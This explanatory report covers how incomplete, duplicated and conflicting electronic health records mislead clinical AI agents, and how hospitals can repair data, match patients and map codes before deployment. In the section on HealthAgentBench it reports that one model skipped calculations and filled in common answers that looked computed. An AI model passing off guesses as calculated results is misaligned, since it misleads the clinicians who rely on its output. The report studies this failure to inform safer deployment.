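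Hospitals fill in FHIR's fields for a laboratory test's code, value and unit differently, so records in the same format can still differ in meaning. In data from German university hospitals, a test such as creatinine could have many codes in LOINC, the international catalog of laboratory tests, and no hospital could be relied on to supply all of them (*A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*). Some German sites marked invalid results with their own in-house codes, which other hospitals' software would not recognize, according to *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data*. An agent that looks for a potassium test under one code may report that the patient has had no recent test when the result is on file under another.

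### How common the faults are

**Medicines.** At a Dutch clinic for liver transplant patients, 27 of 64 patients (42%) took at least one medicine that was missing from the hospital's record, such as an inhaler from their family doctor (*Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting*). In a Spanish emergency department, the electronic prescription record matched what patients were taking in only 35.5% of cases (*Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department*).

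Pharmacy lists have similar problems. *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* covers 327 patients from before the country introduced its national medication list. Of these, 39% had a prescription listed that was no longer current, 34% had a duplicate, 19% had a wrong dose and 32% had a medicine missing. These studies are small and from particular settings, so their rates may not apply to an American clinic.

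A pharmacy may also not be told that a doctor has stopped a drug. *CancelRx implementation* cites a study in which pharmacies dispensed up to 5% of the drugs that prescribers had stopped. About a third of those met criteria for a high risk of harm. The study is more than a decade old, and electronic cancellation messages may have lowered the rate since. Sometimes a doctor records the stop only in a visit note, so the EHR's own medication list isn't updated. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) describes this problem.

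**Diagnoses.** The problem list is the EHR's running list of a patient's conditions. Senior, Tsai and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage* that these lists at Duke University's health system had filled up with duplicates, conflicting entries and diagnoses that no longer applied. Problem lists also omit many conditions. *Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity* compared the lists of emergency patients with heart failure against their full charts. For the ten most common groups of conditions, the share of cases that appeared on the lists ranged from 29% (obesity) to 81%. A listed condition was usually real, so an agent can trust the presence of a diagnosis on the list more than its absence.

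Billing codes can be much less reliable. Zelicha, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for error when relying on administrative data*, examined 28,555 patients at UCLA who had a hernia code and had also had a scan. Scan reports confirmed a hernia in only 36%, probably because doctors code the problem they are investigating, and the code stays in the record after they rule the problem out. Hernia codes seem to be less reliable than most, though. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies of diagnosis codes. In the middle half of the results, between 59% and 91% of patients with a code had the condition.

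**Copied notes.** Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) found in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* that half of the words in 104 million clinical notes duplicated earlier notes. In one intensive care unit, the copied share of trainee doctors' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, according to *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026). A single reviewer in that study checked the copied text in 173 notes against orders, test results and medication records, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most of the errors were omissions, but some notes contradicted the treatment, for example by including a plan to continue a drug that staff had already stopped.

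AI scribes add new errors to patient records. *One note in three* describes a chest pain consultation in which the scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. An agent that relied on this note could advise against aspirin during a heart attack.

Roughly 5% to 10% of hospitals' electronic health records are duplicates, mostly because of mistakes at registration. Combining two people's records is a rarer error but can be more dangerous. When researchers matched patients between UCLA and Cedars-Sinai, two nearby medical centers, the false matches included twins and people with similar common names who shared a birthday (*Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*).

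Units are missing or inconsistent in up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems, even when the test code is correct, according to *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*. Without the unit, a blood glucose of 5 could be normal (in millimoles per liter) or life-threatening (in milligrams per deciliter).

Recorded times are often wrong. Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, had observers time 1,217 events during operations at a children's hospital and compared the results with what nurses entered in the EHR. The nurses entered about half of the events late, and 17% of the times were off by more than a minute. The error rate was 1.3% for events recorded immediately and 38% for those recorded more than 20 minutes late. A one-minute discrepancy rarely matters to an agent, but a longer one can. *Challenges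 and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives the example of a nurse who checks a wound at about 8:20 and enters the observation at 10:13. Software that uses the wrong time will put events in the wrong order.

Each fault can produce a summary that looks perfectly normal to the doctor who reads it:

| Fault | What an agent might do | Why a reader of its summary may not notice |
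|---|---|---|
| Missing outside record | Suggest ibuprofen to a patient who gets a blood thinner elsewhere | A summary with no blood thinner looks the same as one for a patient who takes none |
| Duplicate record | Repeat a test that is filed under the patient's other record | "No recent test" is true of the record the agent searched |
| Two patients' records combined | Avoid penicillin because of somebody else's allergy | The allergy has a date and a source like any other |
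| Outdated medication list | Renew a drug that a doctor has stopped | The drug, the dose and the prescriber's name are all genuine |
| Copied note | Count one old statement as several recent ones | Every citation leads to a real note with a recent date |
| Missing unit | Treat a normal result as an emergency, or the reverse | The summary may show the unit the agent assumed |
| Billing code | Treat a suspected disease as an established one | "History of hernia" omits that the doctor was only considering it |
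| Late entry | Propose a second dose of insulin because the nurse has not yet recorded the first | The summary shows what looks like a missed dose |

### Three doses of one blood thinner

Suppose that a patient had a blood clot in the leg in May. The hospital prescribed rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, at 15 milligrams twice a day for the first three weeks. The patient's clinic then continued it at 20 milligrams once a day. In November, a hematologist in another health system stopped the 20-milligram tablets and prescribed 10 milligrams once a day to prevent another clot. This is a normal course of treatment, so each dose was right at some point. In December the patient asks the clinic for more tablets, and its agent finds three sources:

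| Source | Dose | Date on the entry | When the dose was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge list | 15 mg twice a day | December 1, when the clinic imported the list | First three weeks |
| Clinic medication list | 20 mg once a day | June, with copies in three later visit notes | June to November |
| Hematologist's letter | 10 mg once a day, replacing 20 mg | November | Since November |

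An agent that uses the entry with the latest date chooses 15 milligrams twice a day, because the import gave that date to the oldest prescription. The patient would take three times the correct daily amount and could bleed dangerously.

An agent that goes by the majority finds 20 milligrams in four places and each of the other doses in one. It renews the 20-milligram dose, which the hematologist stopped and which is twice the correct amount. All four entries come from one prescription, though they look like independent confirmation. If the agent counted each source once, it would find no majority.

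If the agent stops to ask, it sends a doctor all three entries, each with its prescription date and entry date. The doctor can call the hematologist or ask the patient to read out the label on the bottle. This takes time, and a patient who runs out of tablets could get another clot, so the request needs a deadline.

Sorting by the date of the prescription would also have given the right answer here. But if the hematologist's letter had never reached the clinic, the agent would have seen only 15 milligrams followed by 20, the standard sequence after a clot. A capable model would have recognized the sequence, concluded that the sources agreed, and renewed 20 milligrams with a convincing explanation. Its medical knowledge would have made the mistake harder to spot. A rule to stop when sources conflict therefore isn't enough, and the agent should also check with the patient. A pharmacy's fill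 history might reveal the new tablets too.

### Experiments with incomplete and conflicting records

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a patient's record doesn't support a request. It used 1,008 pairs of questions based on MIMIC-IV, a research database of real hospital records from 365,000 patients. One question in each pair could be answered from the record. The other differed in a single condition, so that the necessary evidence was missing or contradicted the request. One question asked for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6. An agent reported a dose given at 9:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00 and the patient received no insulin after it, so the correct answer was that no such dose existed.

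Average success across seven models fell from 62.2% on the answerable questions to 37.9% on the others:

| Model | Record supports the question | Record does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |

GPT-5.4 did worst (43.2%) when all the records existed but did not fit together as the question assumed, as in the insulin example. Over four attempts at each question, it solved 82.4% of questions at least once but only 44.5% every time. A hospital that tests an agent only once on each case could therefore overestimate its reliability.

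Telling the models to check the evidence barely helped GPT-5.4 and raised Sonnet 4.6's score on the unsupported questions by only six points. Training worked much better. It raised a small open model, Qwen3-14B, from 5.9% to 62.6% on those questions, above all the larger models without this training, so the weakness seems fixable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

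More recent models still have trouble finding errors when nobody tells them where to look. In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in hospital data, including impossible vital signs and conflicting demographic details. The agents had to search eight tables with more than 800,000 rows in total. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, passed four of the eight tasks. An agent passed only if it found all the required errors, so it may have found most of them in the tasks it failed. Each agent had only one attempt per task.

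Errors can also spread from one AI system to another through the record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this with the records of 300 hospital patients. One model added a possible diagnosis that nothing in the record supported, and a second model, Gemma 4 26B, then summarized the hospital stay. The unsupported diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not.

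The summaries almost always described the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed. This wording may not prevent harm, because a doctor may order tests to rule out a possible disease. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged that 14 contained an unsupported diagnosis. Seven of those diagnoses reached the summary, and five were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem.

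In the same experiment, adding copied human text to the record until it made up half of the total barely changed the models' summaries. Adding the same amount of AI-written summaries made the models' output slightly but consistently worse. Copying may therefore do more harm by preserving outdated statements than by making records longer. The researchers used only open models that they could run themselves, so the rates could be quite different for the strongest commercial models.

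Dates are another source of error. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a model turned mental health records into patient timelines, and human reviewers found at least one dating error in 50 of 52 notes. A common mistake was to give a long-standing medicine the date of the hospital admission, which makes an old prescription look new. Reviewers found 175 errors of this general kind, mostly involving medicines, and an AI checker missed 169 of them.

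Models that compile medication lists also tend to leave drugs out more than they invent them. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested 20 combinations of models and ways of presenting FHIR data, and omissions outnumbered inventions in every one. Omissions are harder for a doctor to catch in review, because the doctor can look up a listed drug that seems odd but has no cue to look for a missing one.

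### The case that AI can cope with messy records

People also handle these records badly, so an agent does not have to be perfect to improve on current practice. An agent can read hundreds of notes, which a doctor can't do in a 15-minute visit. Data entered by people also contain errors. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* describes a model that extracted data from cancer patients' notes. The model disagreed with the routine data on specific values in 8.6% of test cases, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data were wrong.

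The best agents are very good at finding scattered facts. *HealthAgentBench* also included 51 questions that required agents to find data in hospital records and calculate an answer. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 got all 51 right. The older Opus 5 got 48 right when the questions came in smaller groups but only 27 when they came all at once. It skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most common answers from the training examples. A doctor would have had no obvious way to tell these guesses from the calculated answers. The newer models' perfect scores suggest that this failure may be disappearing, at least on clearly defined questions.

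Longer records also seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, was 96.4% accurate on the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% accurate on the longest. But the longest record was about 27,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), and many patients with chronic diseases have far longer records.

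The strongest evidence on medicines comes from MIRA, the autonomous system that diagnosed simulated emergency cases more accurately than physicians. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIRA also asked patients which medicines they took at home and entered them in the record. It captured 95.2% of the medicines on the hospital's list, and 99.6% of its entries were correct.

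That comparison counted only drug names, so an agent that recorded rivaroxaban at any of the three doses would have scored a match. In a separate check of 468 prescriptions, a physician judged 97.6% of the doses correct. But software simulated the patients, answering from their hospital notes with almost perfect consistency. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully capture real patients' omissions and inconsistencies, which make medication lists hard to reconcile.

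An agent with broad access will probably find a buried fact more reliably than a hurried doctor. If the hematologist's letter is in any file it can open, a current model has a good chance of finding it and working out that 10 milligrams is the right dose. There is much less evidence that agents can tell when the letter is missing, or when a normal-looking entry is wrong. Researchers have hardly studied the comparison of conflicting medication lists. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of 94 studies, found that nearly all dealt with extracting medicines from text or images, and only two also dealt with identifying discrepancies.

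## Repairing records and legacy systems before deployment

An agent cannot use a letter that never reached the clinic, however well it reasons. Before switching an agent on, a hospital can retrieve some of the missing data and correct some of the wrong data. The steps are much the same for a modern EHR and a 1990s pharmacy system.

### The repair, step by step

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails | How to measure success |
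|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List data and owners | Contracts, lists of interfaces, interviews with departments | A register of sources, each with a responsible person | A department's spreadsheet stays off the list | Share of the items an agent needs that have a known source and owner |
| 2. Connect sources | Source systems and permission to read them | A regular feed | Entries disappear or change on the way | Share of sampled entries that arrive unchanged |
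| 3. Match patients | Names, birth dates, addresses, other identifiers | One identity that links each patient's records | The software misses a link or joins two people | Missed and false matches among pairs that people have checked |
| 4. Map codes | Local names for tests, drugs and diagnoses | Codes from shared vocabularies | A wrong code looks plausible | Agreement with experts, weighted by how often staff use each code |
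| 5. Convert the structure | Mapped entries | FHIR records or OMOP tables | Details with no place in the new structure vanish | Counts before and after, plus samples compared with the source |
| 6. Check quality | Converted entries | Accepted, corrected and held-back entries | Rules accept plausible errors or reject real extremes | Share of known errors that the checks find |
| 7. Record the origin | Every entry and every change | A history for each entry | An import date overwrites the original date | Share of sampled entries that staff can trace to their source |
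| 8. Deliver in time | Checked entries | Data the agent can use | New entries arrive after the decision | Delay from event to availability, compared with what the task allows |

The owner of a data source should know what its data mean and be able to get them corrected. For example, a laboratory manager may know that one glucose code was used for results from bedside meters until 2019 and from the main analyzer afterwards, which software could hardly infer from the code.

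Hospitals map their local codes to several shared vocabularies. LOINC catalogs laboratory tests and other observations. SNOMED CT describes diagnoses, symptoms and procedures in fine detail, while ICD sorts diagnoses into broader classes for statistics and billing. Converting SNOMED CT to ICD usually loses detail, so keeping both codes is worthwhile.

The right structure depends on the use. FHIR suits exchange, because one system can request a single patient's potassium results from another. OMOP, a common layout for research databases, uses the same tables at every hospital, so researchers can run one query at many of them. A hospital might use OMOP to study how often its renewal agent made mistakes last year. But hospitals often refresh OMOP databases only periodically, so the data may be too old for an agent checking whether a nurse gave insulin ten minutes ago.

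Hospitals should correct errors at the source where possible. If a hospital fixes a wrong dose only in the agent's copy, the next import may bring the error back. Each entry's history should also record the prescription date separately from the import date, which the clinic in the rivaroxaban example failed to do.

### One glucose result from two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each test the same patient's blood glucose. Both measure whole blood and get the same result, but they report it differently.

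| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Local code | GLU | BG-7 |
| Result as sent | 126 mg/dL | 7.0 mmol/L |
| LOINC code for that result | 2339-0 (glucose by mass in blood) | 15074-8 (glucose by moles in blood) |
| Conversion | None | Multiply by 18 |
| Result for comparison | 126 mg/dL, under 2339-0 | 126 mg/dL, under 2339-0 |
| History to keep | Local code and mapping rule | Local code, original value and unit, mapping rule, conversion |

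One millimole of glucose weighs about 180 milligrams and a liter contains ten deciliters, so 1 mmol/L of glucose is about 18 mg/dL. An agent that ignored the units when comparing 126 mg/dL with 7 mmol/L would wrongly conclude that glucose had fallen to a life-threatening level. Correct LOINC codes alone would not be enough to compare the two results, because they have different codes.

*Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* describes software that repairs codes and units with fixed tables instead of a language model. It first changes the LOINC code if the code doesn't fit the unit, then corrects or fills in the unit. It makes a change only if the resulting value falls within a plausible range, which for blood glucose is 40 to 400 mg/dL. If a glucose result arrives as "126 g/dL", a true conversion would give an impossible 126,000 mg/dL, so the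 software treats the unit as a typing error. Each repaired entry includes a log of what changed and why, so staff can reverse the change.

The share of results with a correct unit rose from 73.1% to 99.7% across 6.3 billion records of cancer patients. A unit counts as correct if it agrees with ConcertAI's own table, so the method can score well on a result that is plausible but wrong. Both researchers work for ConcertAI, which also holds the data.

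A glucose result of 20 with no unit would be dangerously low in mg/dL but high in mmol/L, where it equals 360 mg/dL. Only the mmol/L reading is within the plausible range, so a tool that chose the more plausible unit would choose mmol/L. If the true unit was mg/dL, an agent might then propose insulin for a patient who urgently needs sugar. ConcertAI's rule would fill in mg/dL only if the number were between 40 and 400, so it should leave this result for a person to check. Hospitals need to be careful with ranges because they are usually drawn from ordinary results, and the real values outside them tend to belong to the sickest patients.

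### Matching patients by weighted agreement

The United States, unlike England, has no national patient number, partly because Congress has long barred funding for one. American hospitals therefore match patients mainly on names, birth dates, addresses and similar details.

The usual method for linking records gives each field points. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage with a Focus on Linkage Processing* explains the two probabilities behind them: *m* is the chance that a field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and *u* is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement earns log₂(*m*/*u*) points, and disagreement earns log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is negative. The software adds up the points and links the records if the total exceeds a threshold.

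With made-up but reasonable probabilities, the points might be:

| Field | Agrees for the same person (*m*) | Agrees for different people (*u*) | Points for agreement | Points for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| Birth date | 97% | 1 in 30,000 | +14.8 | −5.1 |
| Address | 70% | 1 in 10,000 | +12.8 | −1.7 |

Two records for a patient who has moved house match on name and birth date but not on address, and score 22.9. The records of twins who live together match on birth date and address but not on name, and score 24.3. No threshold gets both cases right, because the twins' records score higher. At a threshold of 20, the software links the records of the patient who moved but also combines the twins' records. At 24, it misses the patient who moved and still combines the twins' records. At 25, it keeps the twins' records apart but misses the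 patient who moved.

Two strangers with the same name and birth date would also score 22.9. In a network with 47 million registrations, about 1.6 records belonging to other people would match any given patient's name and birth date by chance (47 million divided by 1,000 and then by 30,000).

Real systems therefore add fields such as phone number and sex, and special rules for twins and for parents and children. They also have to handle missing fields. *The Data-Adaptive Fellegi-Sunter Model for Probabilistic Record Linkage* (Li, Xu and Grannis, 2022) compares the common practice of counting a missing field as a disagreement with leaving it out of the calculation. In the example, leaving out a blank address would keep the score unchanged instead of lowering it by 1.7 points. Later work by the same group reports that leaving out missing fields makes matching more accurate.

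Another remedy is to buy more information. "Referential" software compares each record with a commercial database of US adults that includes former names and addresses, so it can recognize the patient who moved. Grannis, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching*, tested it on data from Indiana's health information exchange:

| | Ordinary weighted matching | Referential matching |
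|---|---|---|
| True matches found | 63.7% | 93.5% |
| True matches missed | 36.3% | 6.5% |
| Declared matches that were right | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| Pairs of records declared a match | 108.3 million | 159 million |

The referential software found far more matches without becoming less precise. But even at 99.96% precision, roughly 60,000 of the 159 million pairs would be false links. The comparison may also slightly overstate the software's performance, because the people who judged the sampled pairs could see the same kind of reference data. A reference database of adults is also of little use for matching children's records.

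The accuracy of record matching also varies between groups of patients. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* found that weighted matching caught between 70% and 97% of true matches, depending on the patients' age group and the data source. Matching generally did worse where more data were missing. A hospital that checks only its overall rate could miss serious matching problems among newborns or recent immigrants.

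People can settle uncertain matches when records are linked. *Accuracy of Probabilistic Linkage Using the Enhanced Matching System* describes linking two English disease databases without using NHS numbers, with staff reviewing pairs that scored near the threshold for a match. This process missed 5 of 1,071 true matches and made 2 false ones. Those two may have been correct, since the records agreed on everything except the NHS number, which somebody had probably mistyped.

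The right threshold for linking patient records depends on what the agent does. A missed match can hide the fact that a patient takes a blood thinner, while a false match can put someone else's allergy or dose in the patient's record. For an agent that writes prescriptions, it makes sense to link records automatically only at high scores, send the middle range to staff, and have the agent ask the patient about medicines from elsewhere, since a strict threshold will leave some records out.

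### Using AI for the cleaning

Mapping local codes takes experts a long time, so it is an obvious task to give a language model. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, tested an agent called LabBridge on 317 common tests from a Chinese hospital and 288 from an American one. LabBridge translates the test name if necessary, retrieves candidate LOINC codes, and prompts a model five times to choose among them. It then takes the most frequent answer and checks that the code exists.

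LabBridge chose the right code for 81% to 90% of tests, depending on the model. The models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. On the Chinese data, LabBridge was less accurate for the most common 30% of tests (85%) than for the least common (93%). This is a problem because an error in a common test affects more patients. Checking that a code exists doesn't show whether it is the right code for the test.

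People find the task hard too. The two medical graduate students who prepared the answer key chose the same code only 63.4% of the time, and a senior physician settled the rest. Most of their disagreements were about the type of sample, such as serum, plasma or whole blood. The difference matters for glucose because whole blood gives a somewhat lower reading than plasma.

Results for other kinds of mapping vary a lot:

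- **Diagnoses and operations.** *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* reports that the right code was among an AI tool's top five suggestions for about 93% of terms. Staff spent about 75% less time on mapping, though 70% of cases still needed manual work.
- **Database structures.** In *Enabling interoperability across disparate health data sources using Large Language Models*, three models matched fields between research databases and got 314 of 2,583 wrong (12%). Observations, which include laboratory results, accounted for 44% of the errors.
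- **Sets of codes.** *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* asked models for the codes that researchers would use to define conditions and treatments in drug studies. Only 113 of 477 answers matched the experts' lists, and most of the errors were omissions.

The last result slightly understates the models' performance, because in 62 cases they mainly gave codes from a different system than the answer key used. Excluding those cases raises the share of matches from 24% to 27%, which is still poor. An agent that searches for "kidney disease" with an incomplete set of codes would miss patients who have it.

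Human review works better for mappings than for an agent's daily actions because each mapping needs approval only once. The Chinese hospital's data set held 5.85 million results, but 317 common test names covered most of what its emergency patients needed. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each name would finish in about 26 hours and could then leave them until the laboratory changed something. But one careless approval would put the same error into every result with that name, so it is worth having a second person check the mappings for tests that an agent will act on, such as potassium.

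Fixed rules remain the better choice for arithmetic. A language model can suggest that BG-7 means glucose, but ordinary code should multiply by 18.

### Replace, connect or archive

Many of the sources in a hospital's register will be legacy systems. A hospital can deal with each in one of three ways:

| Option | What happens to the old system | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it | Staff and data move to a new one | New entries start out in one modern structure | High cost, disruption, and often years with both systems running |
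| Connect it through an interface layer | It stays in use while other software translates its data, for example into FHIR | Agents can get data sooner, and staff keep their routines | The hospital must maintain both the old system and the translation |
| Copy it to a searchable archive and retire it | It closes, and the copy is read-only | Ends the cost and security risk of running it | The agent gets only what the copy preserved |

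An archive suits a system that nobody enters data into any more, such as one from a clinic the hospital took over. Archiving is risky if it turns coded entries into plain text or scanned images. A doctor can read "allergic to penicillin" in a scan, but the EHR's automatic allergy check probably can't use it. Moving data into a new system carries the same risk. VA OIG's *Medication Management Deficiencies after the New Electronic Health Record Go-Live* (2022) addressed allegations that a veterans' hospital had imported medication lists inaccurately and as free text.

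Auditors found that 11 NHS bodies in Wales spent about £216 million a year on digital services, most of it on keeping existing services running. Shipton reports in *NHS Wales ‘struggling with digital transformation’* that the auditors described a "catch-22" in which aging systems are costly to support and hard to connect to newer ones, but financial pressure makes it hard to pay for change.

### The Veterans Affairs replacement

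The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) serves more than 9 million veterans. Since 2001, it has started four programs to modernize VistA, the record system it has used for more than 30 years, and abandoned the first three. In *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, Harris (2026) described the fourth to Congress in September on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog.

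VA decided in 2017 to buy the health record system now called Oracle Health. It opened the first site in October 2020 and four more in 2022, then halted deployments in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians said the system was not meeting expectations. Apart from one joint hospital with the military in 2024, deployments did not resume until April 2026. MeriTalk's *VA Completes 2026 EHR Rollout With Cleveland, Anchorage Deployments* (2026) reports that VA reached its 2026 target of 13 hospitals on October 24, which brings the total to 19 sites. VA plans 26 more in 2027 and about 170 in total by 2031.

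The cost is still uncertain. VA had committed about $13.84 billion by early 2025. GAO's *Electronic Health Record Modernization* reports estimates of the lifetime cost ranging from VA's own $16.1 billion to an independent $49.8 billion. VA's current internal estimate is about $48 billion, including upkeep. In 2026, VA raised the ceiling on Oracle's contract from $10 billion to $27 billion, which angered members of both parties (FedScoop's *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*). By August, VA had fully implemented only 4 of GAO's 18 recommendations.

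One failure affected data that the new system shared with the old one, VistA. VA gives each medicine an identifying number. When a hospital with the new EHR prescribes a drug, the EHR sends that number to a central database, and hospitals still on VistA use it to check for dangerous interactions and allergies. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by VA's inspector general, found that a coding error had corrupted the numbers for prescriptions filled by mail, which make up about 80% of VA's outpatient prescriptions. Some wrong numbers dated back to October 2020, but staff at a VistA hospital noticed the problem only in March 2023.

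Oracle fixed the software within about a week, but the fix did not correct the numbers already in the database. VA decided to let those numbers expire with the prescriptions, which took until April 2024. In the meantime, data for about 120,000 patients stayed wrong. Investigators then found further errors in medicines and allergies, and VA counted about 250,000 patients as potentially at risk. VA did not know how many had been harmed.

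Before the connection was used, Oracle tested whether data left the new EHR and reached the database, but not whether the data were accurate when a VistA hospital retrieved them. An agent at one of those hospitals could have followed every rule in its scope and still recommended a drug that interacted with another of the patient's drugs. Hospitals should therefore test a connection from end to end by entering a known prescription in the source system and checking what the agent receives.

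The inspector general closed the recommendation to correct the data in February 2025. VA says it now transfers prescriptions with more than 99.9% accuracy and has had no critical safety issues in the 2026 launches (MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026)). If the 780,000 veterans on the new system had five prescriptions each, an error rate of 0.1% would still mean 3,900 incorrect prescriptions.

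VA's experience also shows that replacing a legacy system still requires building interfaces. A large organization that moves one hospital at a time needs the old and new systems to exchange data for years, in VA's case from 2020 to at least 2031.

### NHS programs

In England, each NHS trust, which runs one or more hospitals, buys its own record system. Guy's and St Thomas' in London, for example, launched a £450 million Epic system in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *Electronic health records are still creating issues for patients* (2026). A £1.9 billion national program aimed to have new or upgraded systems in 95% of trusts by March 2026, and HSJ's *Revealed* identified seven trusts that would miss the deadline.

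Many NHS hospitals with electronic records still have poorly connected systems and keep some notes on paper. In a 2025 self-assessment, 93% of NHS providers had an electronic record system, but only 30% had fully integrated data flows in both directions (Digital Health's *Only 30% of trusts with EPRs have integrated data flows, finds DMA* (2026)). In BMJ Group's *A paper-free NHS remains a distant reality, suggests BMJ analysis*, only 39 of 184 trusts said they kept clinical notes without using paper. At the other trusts, an agent could search the whole electronic record and miss a doctor's handwritten notes.

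England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, reviewed 63 of its earlier investigations that involved record systems. In one, a hospital extended its electronic prescribing system from adult wards to children's wards. The system offered adult strengths of a blood thinner in a quick list, and the doctor had to replace the dose by hand. A four-year-old girl who needed 1,520 units twice a day received five doses of 15,000 units, which contributed to bleeding around her brain. Nobody had configured the system to check for this error. In another case, a hospital failed to send some discharge summaries for about a year, partly because staff on one unit were unsure how to sign them off. HSSIB also found that wrong information was very difficult to remove from a patient's record.

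The government wants a Single Patient Record that staff anywhere in England can open. It introduced a bill in May 2026 and promised the first improvements for clinicians as early as 2027, in areas including maternity and frailty care. NHS England's *The Single Patient Record* says that it will connect existing systems where possible, and that those systems will remain the official clinical record. This plan is mostly an interface, but The King's Fund's *The single patient record explained* notes that the bill leaves open whether to build an interface or one central pool of data.

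Connecting the existing systems avoids replacing them again, but any errors in the trusts' records would also appear in the shared view. The health department expects the project to take several years and has warned of "optimism bias" in its own planning, according to Digital Health's *Digital NHS faces ‘optimism bias’ risk after past IT failures* (2026).

### What exchange networks will and won't supply

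US hospitals can get outside records through the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which links large health data networks under one set of rules. A clinic that joins one network can request records from members of the others. ASTP/ONC's *Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) Update* (2026) describes this as one connection to reach partners nationwide.

Members shared 10 million documents in 2024, 464 million in 2025 and 415 million in the first three months of 2026, according to The Sequoia Project (2026), which oversees the network for the government. Many of these documents could be copies of the same information or contain nothing new.

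Access has also been uneven. The Sequoia Project's *TEFCA Treatment Exchange Purpose Changes Under Consideration* (2026) explains that members must answer requests made for treatment, but that in February some health care providers still could not make them. By July, the Sequoia Project had approved new rules for treatment requests and for vetting those who make them.

TEFCA might deliver the cardiologist's note with the halved dose to the lisinopril agent. It would not correct the clinic's list, establish which dose is current, or find a note that the cardiologist's system had filed under a duplicate record.

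Insurers will be another source of patient data. A 2024 federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid programs and many plans on the federal insurance marketplace to open several FHIR connections, most by January 2027. These will let doctors retrieve a patient's claims, some clinical data and the status of prior authorizations (except those for drugs), and let a new insurer get records from the old one. Claims can reveal a cardiology visit the clinic did not know about. But they are bills, so they would not explain why the cardiologist changed the dose, and their diagnosis codes are often unreliable.

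The European Health Data Space, an EU law that took effect in March 2025, goes further because it also sets requirements for the makers of EHR software. Their products will have to import and export records in a common European format and log access to them. The main dates for patient care are:

- **March 2029:** patient summaries and electronic prescriptions
- **March 2031:** medical images, laboratory results and hospital discharge reports

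A European hospital that wants an agent to use outside laboratory results therefore can't count on this law for several years. Even then, a common format will make the data easier to read, but it won't make an old medication list accurate.

### Repair everything first, or only what one agent needs?

The case for repairing everything first is that an agent may need data nobody expected it to need. For instance, a repair limited to the clinic's own prescriptions would have missed the supplement in the high-potassium example. Separate repairs for each agent can also conflict, as when one team maps a glucose code to whole blood and another maps it to plasma. The hospital also pays to repeat some of the same work each time it repairs data for a new agent.

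The main argument against repairing records and legacy systems before deployment is the time it takes. VA has spent nine years on its current system replacement and expects to need five more. A full repair also never quite ends, because laboratories change their codes, patients move, and doctors keep adding entries to lists. A hospital that waited for clean data would probably never deploy an agent. It would also have to guess which faults matter, which is fairly clear once the agent has a specific task.

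For the lisinopril agent, a hospital needs to repair only the few items the agent reads before each renewal, not 20 years of X-rays. These items include prescriptions from other doctors and any pregnancy or new diagnosis that would make the drug unsafe. A team could repair these data in months, then test them by having a pharmacist call 200 patients and compare what they take with the agent's data. If the pharmacist found no wrong doses, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, but the hospital would have a much better estimate than it has now.

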